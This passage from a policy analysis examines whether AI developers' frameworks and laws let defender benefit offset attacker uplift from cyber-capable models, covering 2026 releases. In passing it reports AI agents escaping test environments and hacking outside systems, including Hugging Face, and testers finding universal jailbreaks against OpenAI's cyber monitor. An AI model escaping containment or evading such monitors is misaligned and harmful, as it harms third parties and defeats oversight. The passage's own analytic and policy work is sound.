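Attack indicators can move in different directions, so a developer may be tempted to choose one afterwards. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) had seen no increase in attackers' use of zero-days as of September 2026, and suggests that attackers are doing well enough with flaws that are years old. A developer that tracked only zero-days could therefore miss a large rise in attacks on unpatched systems.

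Organisations keep their own patching records, so a developer that wants to rely on patch coverage would have to get a sample of organisations to share theirs, or scan publicly reachable systems over the internet. If it can do neither, it has no good basis for forecasting 75% coverage.

The test can also do harm. By the time a general release of Model Z fails the six-month test, attackers have caused $750 million of damage instead of $500 million. If only verified defenders have the model and attempts rise to 1,100 a year, the damage in those six months is $550 million, so a failed test adds $50 million of damage instead of $250 million. This is a good reason to start with restricted access, although selected defenders may patch faster than everyone else and make the forecast look better than it is. If people can download the model, the developer cannot reverse the release.

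### OpenAI's claim about trusted defenders

OpenAI argues that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. This prominent claim about defender benefit can be tested against the same seven requirements.

The claim partly meets the requirement for a baseline, because OpenAI compares its approach with unrestricted release and with release to a small group of partners. But OpenAI gives no figure for the harm expected under any of the three. The claim also has no stated period, because "faster" comes with no end date.

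The claim refers to equipping defenders rather than to expected patch coverage, so a hospital that has access to a model but never installs the patches might count as equipped. Lawfare argued that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete strategy for turning access to models into better defence for the organisations that most need it.

The missing attack indicator matters most, because whether the claim is true may depend on what "adapt" means. If adapting means building an exploit from a published patch, attackers may already be faster, because a model can do this in under an hour and patches take days to install. If it means getting a model as good as the one defenders have, defenders may be months ahead.

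The wording also sets no standard of evidence, names no outside judge and specifies no result that would change OpenAI's mind. It meets only one of the seven requirements, and only in part. OpenAI's December 2025 goal of bringing "significant advantages for defenders" is even harder to test because it includes no comparison with attackers.

This is a one-sentence statement of strategy in a policy paper, so it would be unfair to expect a full risk assessment. But a developer would need to add much more to justify a particular release. For example, OpenAI could predict that within a year most members of its access programme will fix critical flaws within two weeks of learning about them, and that attackers will exploit fewer than one in ten of those flaws before members fix them. It could then promise to narrow access if either prediction failed, and let an outside institute check the records.

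### Estimating net risk with a Bayesian network

Such a prediction depends on several uncertain quantities, which can be tracked with a diagram called a Bayesian network. Each node in the diagram is an uncertain quantity, such as patching speed, with a probability for each of its possible states, such as fast or slow. An arrow between two nodes means that the state of one affects the probabilities of the other. When someone learns the state of one node, they can use the rules of probability to update the rest.

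Jackson and colleagues propose using these networks to set cyber risk thresholds, because most companies treat a threshold as a yes-or-no line and ignore how likely the harm is. They sketch a network for phishing in which some nodes describe the attack, such as how well an AI model writes, and others describe defences, such as email filters. The outcome is whether an employee opens the malicious email. A network with nodes for both sides could help estimate net risk, although Jackson and colleagues did not design the method for netting.

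A very small network for Model Z would have one arrow from patching speed to yearly harm and another to the result of an early scan. Once the patches are in place, harm is $825 million a year if patching was fast and reached 75% coverage, and $1,050 million if it was slow and reached only 50%. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance of fast patching, so expected harm is $915 million a year, which is $85 million less than without a release.

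A month after the release, a scan finds that hardly anyone has installed the patches. The developer had estimated in advance that such a bad start would happen 10% of the time if patching was going to be fast and 80% of the time if it was going to be slow. It updates as follows:

1. The chance of fast patching together with a bad start was 60% × 10%, or 6%.
2. The chance of slow patching together with a bad start was 40% × 80%, or 32%.
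3. The bad start has happened, so the chance of fast patching is now 6 out of 38, or about 16%.
4. Expected harm rises to about $1,014 million, so the release no longer looks worthwhile.

A developer could cheat by starting with a more optimistic estimate. If it had put the chance of fast patching at 90%, the same scan would lower that chance only to about 53%, and expected harm would still be well below $1,000 million. But a second, independent scan with an equally bad result would lower it to about 12%, and the release would look harmful again. A developer can still start out too optimistic, but the network makes its starting estimate visible and lowers the estimate with each bad scan.

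The inputs would come from many places. Jackson and colleagues suggest the following:

| What the network needs to include | Possible sources |
|---|---|
| How much the model helps attackers | Hacking tests, attempts to get past its safeguards |
| What attackers are doing | Past attack numbers, threat intelligence, prices of criminal AI tools |
| How well defences work | Detection tests, the time it takes to contain a break-in |
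| Whether organisations use those defences | Costs, studies of staff, how often organisations update their systems |

Where data are missing, experts give estimates weighted by their confidence, and analysts adjust these estimates as data arrive. Ecologists and shipping researchers already use Bayesian networks this way for problems with few past cases, such as ship collisions.

A phishing study that Jackson and colleagues cite shows why a net assessment needs to account for how widely defences are used as well as how well they work. In the study, 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written messages, compared with 12% for traditional phishing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every mailbox had such a filter, and the messages it missed were as persuasive as the rest, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages would get a click. If only half of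 mailboxes had it, the figure would be about 28%. The filter would have to protect about 80% of mailboxes to bring clicks back down to 12%.

Researchers could test a finished network by giving it only the data available before a known attack campaign and checking whether it predicts the campaign. They could also ask security experts whether it leaves out an important route of attack. Jackson and colleagues have so far built only small illustrative models, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Someone also has to update the network's structure as attackers change their methods.

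Even a good network would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a question for society and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little control over the companies that decide.

### Measurable criteria in company frameworks

Many criticisms of AI companies' safety rules concern vague safeguards, a separate problem from netting. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without saying how much is sufficient. Stein-Perlman approves of the section on marginal risk, which lets OpenAI relax safeguards if another company's model is already dangerous enough, provided OpenAI remains more protective than that company.

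The Midas Project, another watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. OpenAI could add the safeguards and clarify the wording and still make untestable claims about defender benefit. But vague wording does make netting harder to detect. A company can judge its safeguards "sufficient" partly because it expects defenders to benefit, without disclosing that reasoning.

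*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the research group SaferAI, provides the most systematic evidence on vagueness. SaferAI's researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0%, for a practice the company did not mention, to 100%, for a commitment that could hardly be better. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

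Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several of the lowest results concern numbers a net-risk estimate would need.

| What SaferAI looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk in terms of probability and severity | No company above 10% |
| Numerical capability thresholds | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or below |
| Monitoring of outside risks, such as attackers' abilities | 10 of 12 at 10% or below |
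| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All 12 at 0% |

SaferAI's example of a numerical target for safeguards is that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them should succeed. No company had committed to anything like that. The result for outside risks is especially relevant to netting, because a developer that doesn't track attackers can't tell when its forecast of their behaviour was wrong.

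These scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 revision. They did not score estimates of defender benefit, although they gave Meta a little credit for hoping its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

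Some companies have shown that more precise rules are possible. Jackson and colleagues note that the AI company Magic defined one of its thresholds as a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks, but it later removed this measure.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% in governance, which includes audits and independent oversight, probably because companies can adopt practices from banks and nuclear operators. It would score only 39% in risk analysis, which includes most of the numbers in the table, and SaferAI suggests that good methods may not exist yet. Developers could therefore appoint an outside judge for their claims about defender benefit now,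 but giving that judge reliable numbers may take new research.

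## Whether company frameworks and laws allow defender benefit to be subtracted

Company frameworks rarely let a developer subtract defender benefit from the risk of releasing a model. The clearest exception is in Google's framework, where the benefits of publishing a model's weights can outweigh the risks. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Some companies may also consider what their rivals have released, but they do this to judge how much risk their own model adds, whether or not defenders benefit. The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York don't direct developers to subtract benefit either.

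A company can't assume that it may count benefit just because its framework doesn't mention it. If a company promises to release a model only once its safeguards are sufficient, a large benefit to hospitals doesn't meet that condition. Vaguer words such as "acceptable" leave more room for a company to count benefit without disclosing it.

The table shows where defender benefit can count under the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Anthropic's policy and two OpenAI documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties.

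| Text | Drawing the threshold | Judging the crossing | Accepting residual risk | Granting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No mention | Firms "must" weigh it | Firms "must" weigh it when choosing safeguards | Only as part of choosing safeguards |
| Google | No mention | No mention | Yes, for protecting or publishing weights | No mention |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Only in the reasons for High | No mention | No mention | No mention |
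| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Meta | Formerly, in one cyber threshold | Formerly, through that threshold | Possibly, but only below High | No mention |
| Anthropic's general aim | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### What firms "must" weigh

The Frontier Model Forum uses the strongest wording, writing that firms "must also weigh and consider defender benefits". The sentence appears in a report on emerging consensus among the Forum's members and doesn't bind them. The Forum also notes there that only some frameworks mention AI's effect on defenders, so the "must" goes further than many members' own rules.

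A developer can weigh defender benefit without subtracting it from attacker uplift. Suppose two filters reduce attacker uplift equally, but one blocks every question about malware and the other blocks only requests to write it. A developer that picks the narrower filter has weighed defender benefit without accepting more harm. Another developer might subtract the benefit, using neither filter because it expects defenders to gain more than attackers. Both could claim to have followed the Forum's advice, which doesn't specify a method, a standard of evidence or a limit on how much harm a benefit can justify.

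### Google's clauses on theft, rivals and open weights

Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this against a world without generative AI.

The sentence ties "expected harm" to the help that attackers receive, so the phrase more naturally refers to attacker uplift alone than to the harm after defenders have also used the model.

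Google does take cyber-defence into account when it decides how well to protect a model's weights from theft. It recommends mid-level security for models at the cyber threshold, with measures such as background checks, teams that look for insider threats and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated cyber-defence and changes in society to reduce the effects of a theft, so it considers more expensive protection probably unwarranted.

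Suppose stronger security would cost $30 million and prevent a theft that would lead to $40 million of damage. By this reasoning, the security is worth buying, but not if automated defence would cut the damage to $20 million. A developer that forgoes the security in that case accepts a higher risk of theft because of a forecast about defenders.

It is hard to tell how much difference this makes in practice. Google recommends the same level of security for its chemical and biological threshold, even though it considers defences against some of those weapons difficult to build. Its reason for that threshold is that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

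The clause on rivals applies when Google releases a model to outsiders. Google has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

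Google therefore uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, and today's public models as the baseline for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can cross the threshold and still need weaker safeguards than if Google had been the first to build a model that capable. The "boiling frog" problem could arise this way under Google's rules, even if no defender benefits.

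In Google's framework, the clause on open weights comes closest to allowing benefits to be subtracted from risks. Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google normally requires adequate safeguards on its use and adequate protection of its weights. It can waive the protection of the weights if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google doesn't limit this to benefits for defenders, so it could also count scientific or commercial uses. It also doesn't explain how to measure the benefits or who should check the estimate.

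Even so, Google would need more than an expected net benefit to publish a dangerous model under this clause. It would also have to meet the condition on safeguards, which would be hard for a powerful cyber model, since publishing weights may, as Google warns, let people remove the safeguards. Google would have to show that the residual risk was acceptable anyway, for example because people could already download an equally capable model.

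### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions defence in its reasons for the High threshold, but not in the test for reaching it. A model at High removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, which OpenAI fears "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, however defenders use it.

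Once a model reaches High, OpenAI also expects to contribute to better policies and tools for cyber-defence. It lists this next to its requirements for security and safeguards against misuse. Under this text, OpenAI should help defenders in addition to applying safeguards, and helping them doesn't reduce the safeguards required.

The strength of defences could matter earlier, when OpenAI decides which risks to track. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If defenders became able to contain every attack within minutes, someone could argue that cyber harm no longer met this criterion. If OpenAI accepted that argument, it would have no cyber threshold at all, which would be a much bigger change than raising the threshold. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, so this remains hypothetical.

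Under OpenAI's framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. It considers the model's capability, the ways the model could cause severe harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk from other companies' models, but defender benefit isn't listed. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can accept residual risk, even without the group's involvement. The framework doesn't list the reasons they may rely on, but it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

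The framework also treats control over who gets access as a safeguard. OpenAI can argue that the people who receive a model won't misuse it, based on identity checks or existing customer relationships. The framework considers whether these people are trustworthy but not how much good they would do, though OpenAI's application rules for Daybreak do cover that.

The framework has a separate section for the case where a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done and meeting three conditions:

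- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this.

Suppose a rival has published, without safeguards, a model equivalent to Model X, the invented hospital-hacking model. OpenAI could loosen the filters on its own version but would have to keep some of them and announce the change. Google's clause on rivals includes neither requirement. Either company would argue that attackers already have the capability, without counting the $25 million of damage that defenders could avert with Model X.

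OpenAI could still count defender benefit under the phrase "overall risk of severe harm". If looser filters let attackers do $5 million more damage but let defenders prevent $8 million, OpenAI might claim that overall risk had not increased. The wording doesn't exclude this reading, but it would be a weak basis for a general right to subtract benefit, because the section is headed "Marginal risk" and concerns what other developers have released.

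OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, whereas its Preparedness Framework concerns disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. When OpenAI decides whether to accept a residual risk, it considers how large and how likely the harm is, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and what safety margin it needs, but not the model's benefits. If the risk is too high, it doesn't release the model without further safeguards.

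OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording those conditions would be useful if a developer ever relied on defender benefit. The developer could state, for example, that its justification fails if fewer than two thirds of systems have the patches after six months.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

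OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had few rules for that level. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

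Eleven days later, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI needed the new rules before it had finished them. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Both documents apply the existing framework. In late September, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

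The most recent account of OpenAI's practices, the company's own *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 18, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. None of these announcements presents a finished replacement for the April 2025 text.

The changes so far concern how OpenAI contains and monitors models, especially during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the November document treats Daybreak as one of the protections that limit what attackers can use. That fits the existing framework, in which restricting access reduces risk rather than counting as a benefit to weigh against it.

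A new version of OpenAI's framework will have to define adequate protection for models at the Critical level. OpenAI will write that definition with a Critical model already on the market, so it has a reason to choose a standard that the model meets. It could do so by adding a clause on defender benefit, although it has not proposed one in anything it has published about the rewrite.

### Meta's change of wording

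One of Meta's cyber thresholds used to depend on how quickly defenders could respond. The Frontier Model Forum quotes it as the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them".

Suppose attackers using a new model would need two days to find a flaw in an email program and exploit it. The program's maker, using the same model, could find the flaw and patch every copy in one day. Under the old wording, Meta could have concluded that the model was below the threshold, even though the model could write the exploit. If the patch took three days to reach users, the same model would have been above the threshold.

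In the current version, Meta's answer to this threshold no longer depends on defenders, including how quickly the email company patches. Meta now asks whether a model can find and exploit flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, and do so much faster or more cheaply than would be possible without frontier AI. Patches could still avert the broader outcome Meta wants to prevent, which involves mass casualties or significant financial loss. But Meta sets a model's risk level by whether the model could substantially contribute to the attack scenario before any safeguards are applied.

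Meta has also reduced the role of benefit in its release decisions. Its earlier framework weighed risks against benefits for any model below its top threshold. Meta may now release a model rated High or Critical only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For models initially rated moderate or lower, it may consider "additional factors", which could include benefit.

Under its framework, Meta still writes down a model's anticipated benefits when it plans the model. It uses them, along with the model's expected abilities and intended uses, to choose similar models for comparison. This step does not offset the benefits against risk.

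### Anthropic's general aim

The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's cyber threshold as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to investigate this capability but did not attach the fixed safeguards that came with its formal thresholds. It also said it would consider tiered access for models with advanced cyber abilities.

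Anthropic replaced that policy later in February 2026. The new policy includes the aim that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which gives broader support for weighing benefit than anything in OpenAI's two frameworks. But this is a statement of purpose and doesn't settle whether benefit should affect the threshold, the safeguards or the choice of users, or whether a large benefit can excuse an otherwise unacceptable risk. A developer could pursue the same aim by setting a strict limit on harm and maximizing benefit within it.

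### Thresholds that move as defences improve

Defenders can affect whether a model reaches a threshold, even if the threshold doesn't mention them. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to exploits for "hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems are patched and configured to be difficult to break into. If defenders use AI to fix many flaws in their systems this year, hardened systems will be more secure next year, and a model that would reach Critical today might then fall short. Meta similarly tests one cyber scenario against the security practices typical of the kind of organisation under attack, and those practices may also improve.

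This differs from subtracting defender benefit because a developer gets credit only for improvements that defenders have already made. A tester runs the model against real systems with their current patches, so a forecast that owners will install more patches next year doesn't change the result.

Testing a model against well-defended targets has two weaknesses. The Forum notes that companies have not agreed on best practice in security, so a tester can make a model look less dangerous by choosing unusually well-defended targets. Many targets also aren't hardened, and a model that can no longer break into a bank with improved defences may still be able to shut down a rural clinic running ten-year-old software.

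A threshold can also move because of what attackers already have. The Forum's report quotes Amazon's threshold, which a model reaches if it materially helps a moderately skilled attacker "beyond other publicly available research or tools." If someone publishes a free tool that finds and exploits new flaws, an Amazon model that does the same adds less and may no longer reach the threshold. Google and Meta prevent this by comparing a model with a world without generative or frontier AI when they judge whether it has crossed their cyber thresholds.

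### Duties to publish and duties to limit risk

If a law only requires a company to publish its rules for handling severe risks, the company decides whether to count defender benefit in those rules. If the law limits the risk itself, a regulator or court may eventually have to decide whether defender benefit can make a risk acceptable.

| Law or code | Must the company publish its rules? | Does it limit the risk? | Is there a rule for subtracting benefit? |
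|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, and follow them | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No general duty | Yes, by requiring companies to reduce systemic risk | No |
| EU code of practice | A summary, where needed | Yes, the risk must be "acceptable" | No |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before release. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or forbid releasing a model that exceeds one.

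The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets this duty. The framework makes no exception for models that would help defenders more than attackers. If OpenAI judged a model's residual risk to be above the acceptable level but released it anyway for that reason, it would probably break the law as well as its own rules. OpenAI could add an exception, but this would be a material change, so the law would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

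SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, though it protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by knowingly exaggerating defender benefit to make a model seem safe, but probably not by merely being too optimistic.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An attack on a hospital may fall outside this definition if a criminal directs the model step by step. OpenAI's framework defines cyber risk more broadly, to include making attacks easier for malicious people.

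SB 53's limited rule on marginal risk excludes information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). An explanation of an attack therefore counts in the developer's favour if it comes from a textbook but not if it comes from a rival's chatbot. On this point, California's baseline is stricter than the clauses in which Google and OpenAI consider rivals' releases.

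New York came closer to limiting risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

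The word "unreasonable" could have given developers a clear legal basis for counting defender benefit. In US negligence law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the act. A developer could have argued that the risk of a release was reasonable because the model helped hospitals fix their software. A court applying the prohibition would then have had reason to weigh that benefit against the risk. This would have had the advantage of letting the developer's opponents challenge its estimate.

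### Voluntary federal guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The second draft, from January 2025, emphasises marginal risk, so a developer should compare its model with the tools that malicious people already have. That comparison doesn't involve subtracting defenders' gains.

NIST's general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which OpenAI cites as an influence on its own approach, gives benefit a clearer place. NIST asks organisations to examine and document an AI system's potential benefits, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A developer could therefore follow this advice whether it subtracts benefits from risks or keeps a fixed limit on harm.

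### The EU's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the models' capabilities. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

On that definition, helping defenders can reduce a risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. For example, if a developer's model produces patches for hospital software, the patches work like a safeguard, because attackers who use the same model are less likely to succeed against hospitals. But fixing an old flaw at a bank doesn't make an attack on a hospital any less likely. A developer that subtracts the bank's benefit from the risk to hospitals is offsetting one group's harm with another's gain, which the definition doesn't provide for.

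Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set measurable risk tiers, include a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must keep risk below a set level, but each developer proposes and justifies its own level. The code's test for accepting a risk doesn't list benefit as a reason. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

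The code does account for defenders elsewhere. It lists the offense-defense balance as something that can make a model risky, so a developer may have to examine whether defenders can keep up. It also encourages safeguards that target dangerous uses while preserving beneficial ones. But neither passage lets a developer release a model whose risk remains unacceptable after safeguards.

The code allows a developer to do a lighter assessment if its model is at least as safe as a reference model, but only if the reference model's own risks are acceptable. A rival's model with unacceptable risks wouldn't qualify, even if many attackers were already using it.

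The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore reject a developer's view of what is acceptable, including one based on defender benefit.

The first test of these powers may concern a different problem, AI agents escaping their test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their agents got out and hacked other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

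Those incidents happened during testing, so the investigations might not address whether help to defenders can justify a release. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, a developer that was only testing a cyber model would not have to justify the model's risk under the act, even if the model attacked someone else's computers.

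## What developers relied on when they released or withheld models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic justified releasing highly cyber-capable models mainly by pointing to their safeguards. Their published reasons don't include a calculation that subtracts defender benefit from attacker uplift. They openly considered defender benefit when deciding who received the strongest cyber abilities, and it less visibly influenced how much their filters blocked.

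If a developer's stated reasons would support the same decision about a model that was useless to defenders, then defender benefit accompanied the decision but was not a reason for it. The table applies this test to the year's main decisions.

| Model | Decision | Main stated reason | Role of defender benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | General release | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Influenced how strict the safeguards were |
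| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Selected partners only | Broad access could speed up attacks | Ground for giving it to the partners |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | General release, with risky requests diverted | Safeguards are robust enough | Not a ground |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Small group of defenders | Same model, for defensive work | Ground for giving them access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July) | General release | Rated High, with stronger safeguards | No role in the rating |
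| GPT-6 Astra (September) | General release after a delay | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Ground for giving vetted defenders more |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | Same split as in June | Strong safeguards on the public version | Ground for access to Mythos 5.2 |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with it, describes three kinds of test. The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. It succeeded in 90% of its attempts to find and exploit flaws in web applications, up from 87% for its predecessor, and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight. No earlier model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three kinds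 of test.

OpenAI considered passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack. The model also failed every challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. OpenAI still applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Neither account gives defenders' ability to write patches with the same model as a reason to lower the rating.

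The safeguards included trained refusals, penalties for accounts that misused the model, and a monitor that checked requests and answers. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor, using slightly earlier models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which evade a safeguard on many different requests, and found six that worked on every sample request and 14 that worked on most of them. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, this jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI had provided.

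OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It argued that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, that it could still detect people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The Institute's result weakens the first argument, although most criminals are less skilled than its testers, and hundreds of failed attempts might attract attention. OpenAI also acknowledged that a criminal might pass its vetting or split an attack into harmless-looking steps. Its reasons for accepting the remaining risk did not depend on how much defenders would benefit.

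Defender benefit affected how strict the safeguards were. Users who logged in got the model's strongest cyber abilities by default, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. The model also followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking but, as OpenAI pointed out, was more helpful with legitimate work. Accepting slightly weaker refusals in return for more helpful answers is a small trade between risk and benefit, but OpenAI didn't state how much added harm it would accept for a given amount of help.

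The closest OpenAI came to explicitly weighing defender benefit against attacker uplift was a promise to invest in and monitor "both sides of this balance", meaning stopping attackers and supporting defenders. But it said its safeguards at launch were mainly for stopping attackers, and it expected support for defenders to become centrally important in the medium term, as similar abilities spread. That expectation is a reason to help defenders prepare, and OpenAI didn't use it to excuse any of the risk at launch.

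### The dispute over OpenAI's February safeguards

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI answered that a model rated High needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

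OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove its claim, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on tests of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the rule ambiguous.

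OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53, under which fines could reach millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Neither side argued about defender benefit, but the dispute is relevant to weighing that benefit against attacker uplift because OpenAI decided what its own rule meant in the same document it used to justify the release. Outsiders could at least compare that interpretation with the rule's published text. They would have had much less to check if OpenAI had relied on a private estimate of how many attacks defenders would prevent.

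### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its safety policy didn't require this. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model had solved all 35 hacking puzzles in one test on every attempt. It reproduced 83% of the known flaws in a larger test, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. In a standardised Firefox test, nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it could exploit four in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one. Outside testers found that it was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

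Anthropic concluded that the abilities that made the model valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks if it were broadly available, so it gave the model to a small number of partners "to prioritize its use for cyber defense". Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, and that OpenAI was preparing a security product for a small set of partners.

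Anthropic gave the model to its partners because it could help defenders, but would have had a reason to keep it from the public even if it couldn't. Defender benefit also affected the safeguards. Anthropic monitored the partners' requests without automatically blocking dangerous ones, but planned to block many of the same requests in any general release of a model with strong cyber abilities. This fits the position that developers may use defender benefit to decide who gets access, except that Anthropic didn't publish a fixed limit on the harm that access could add.

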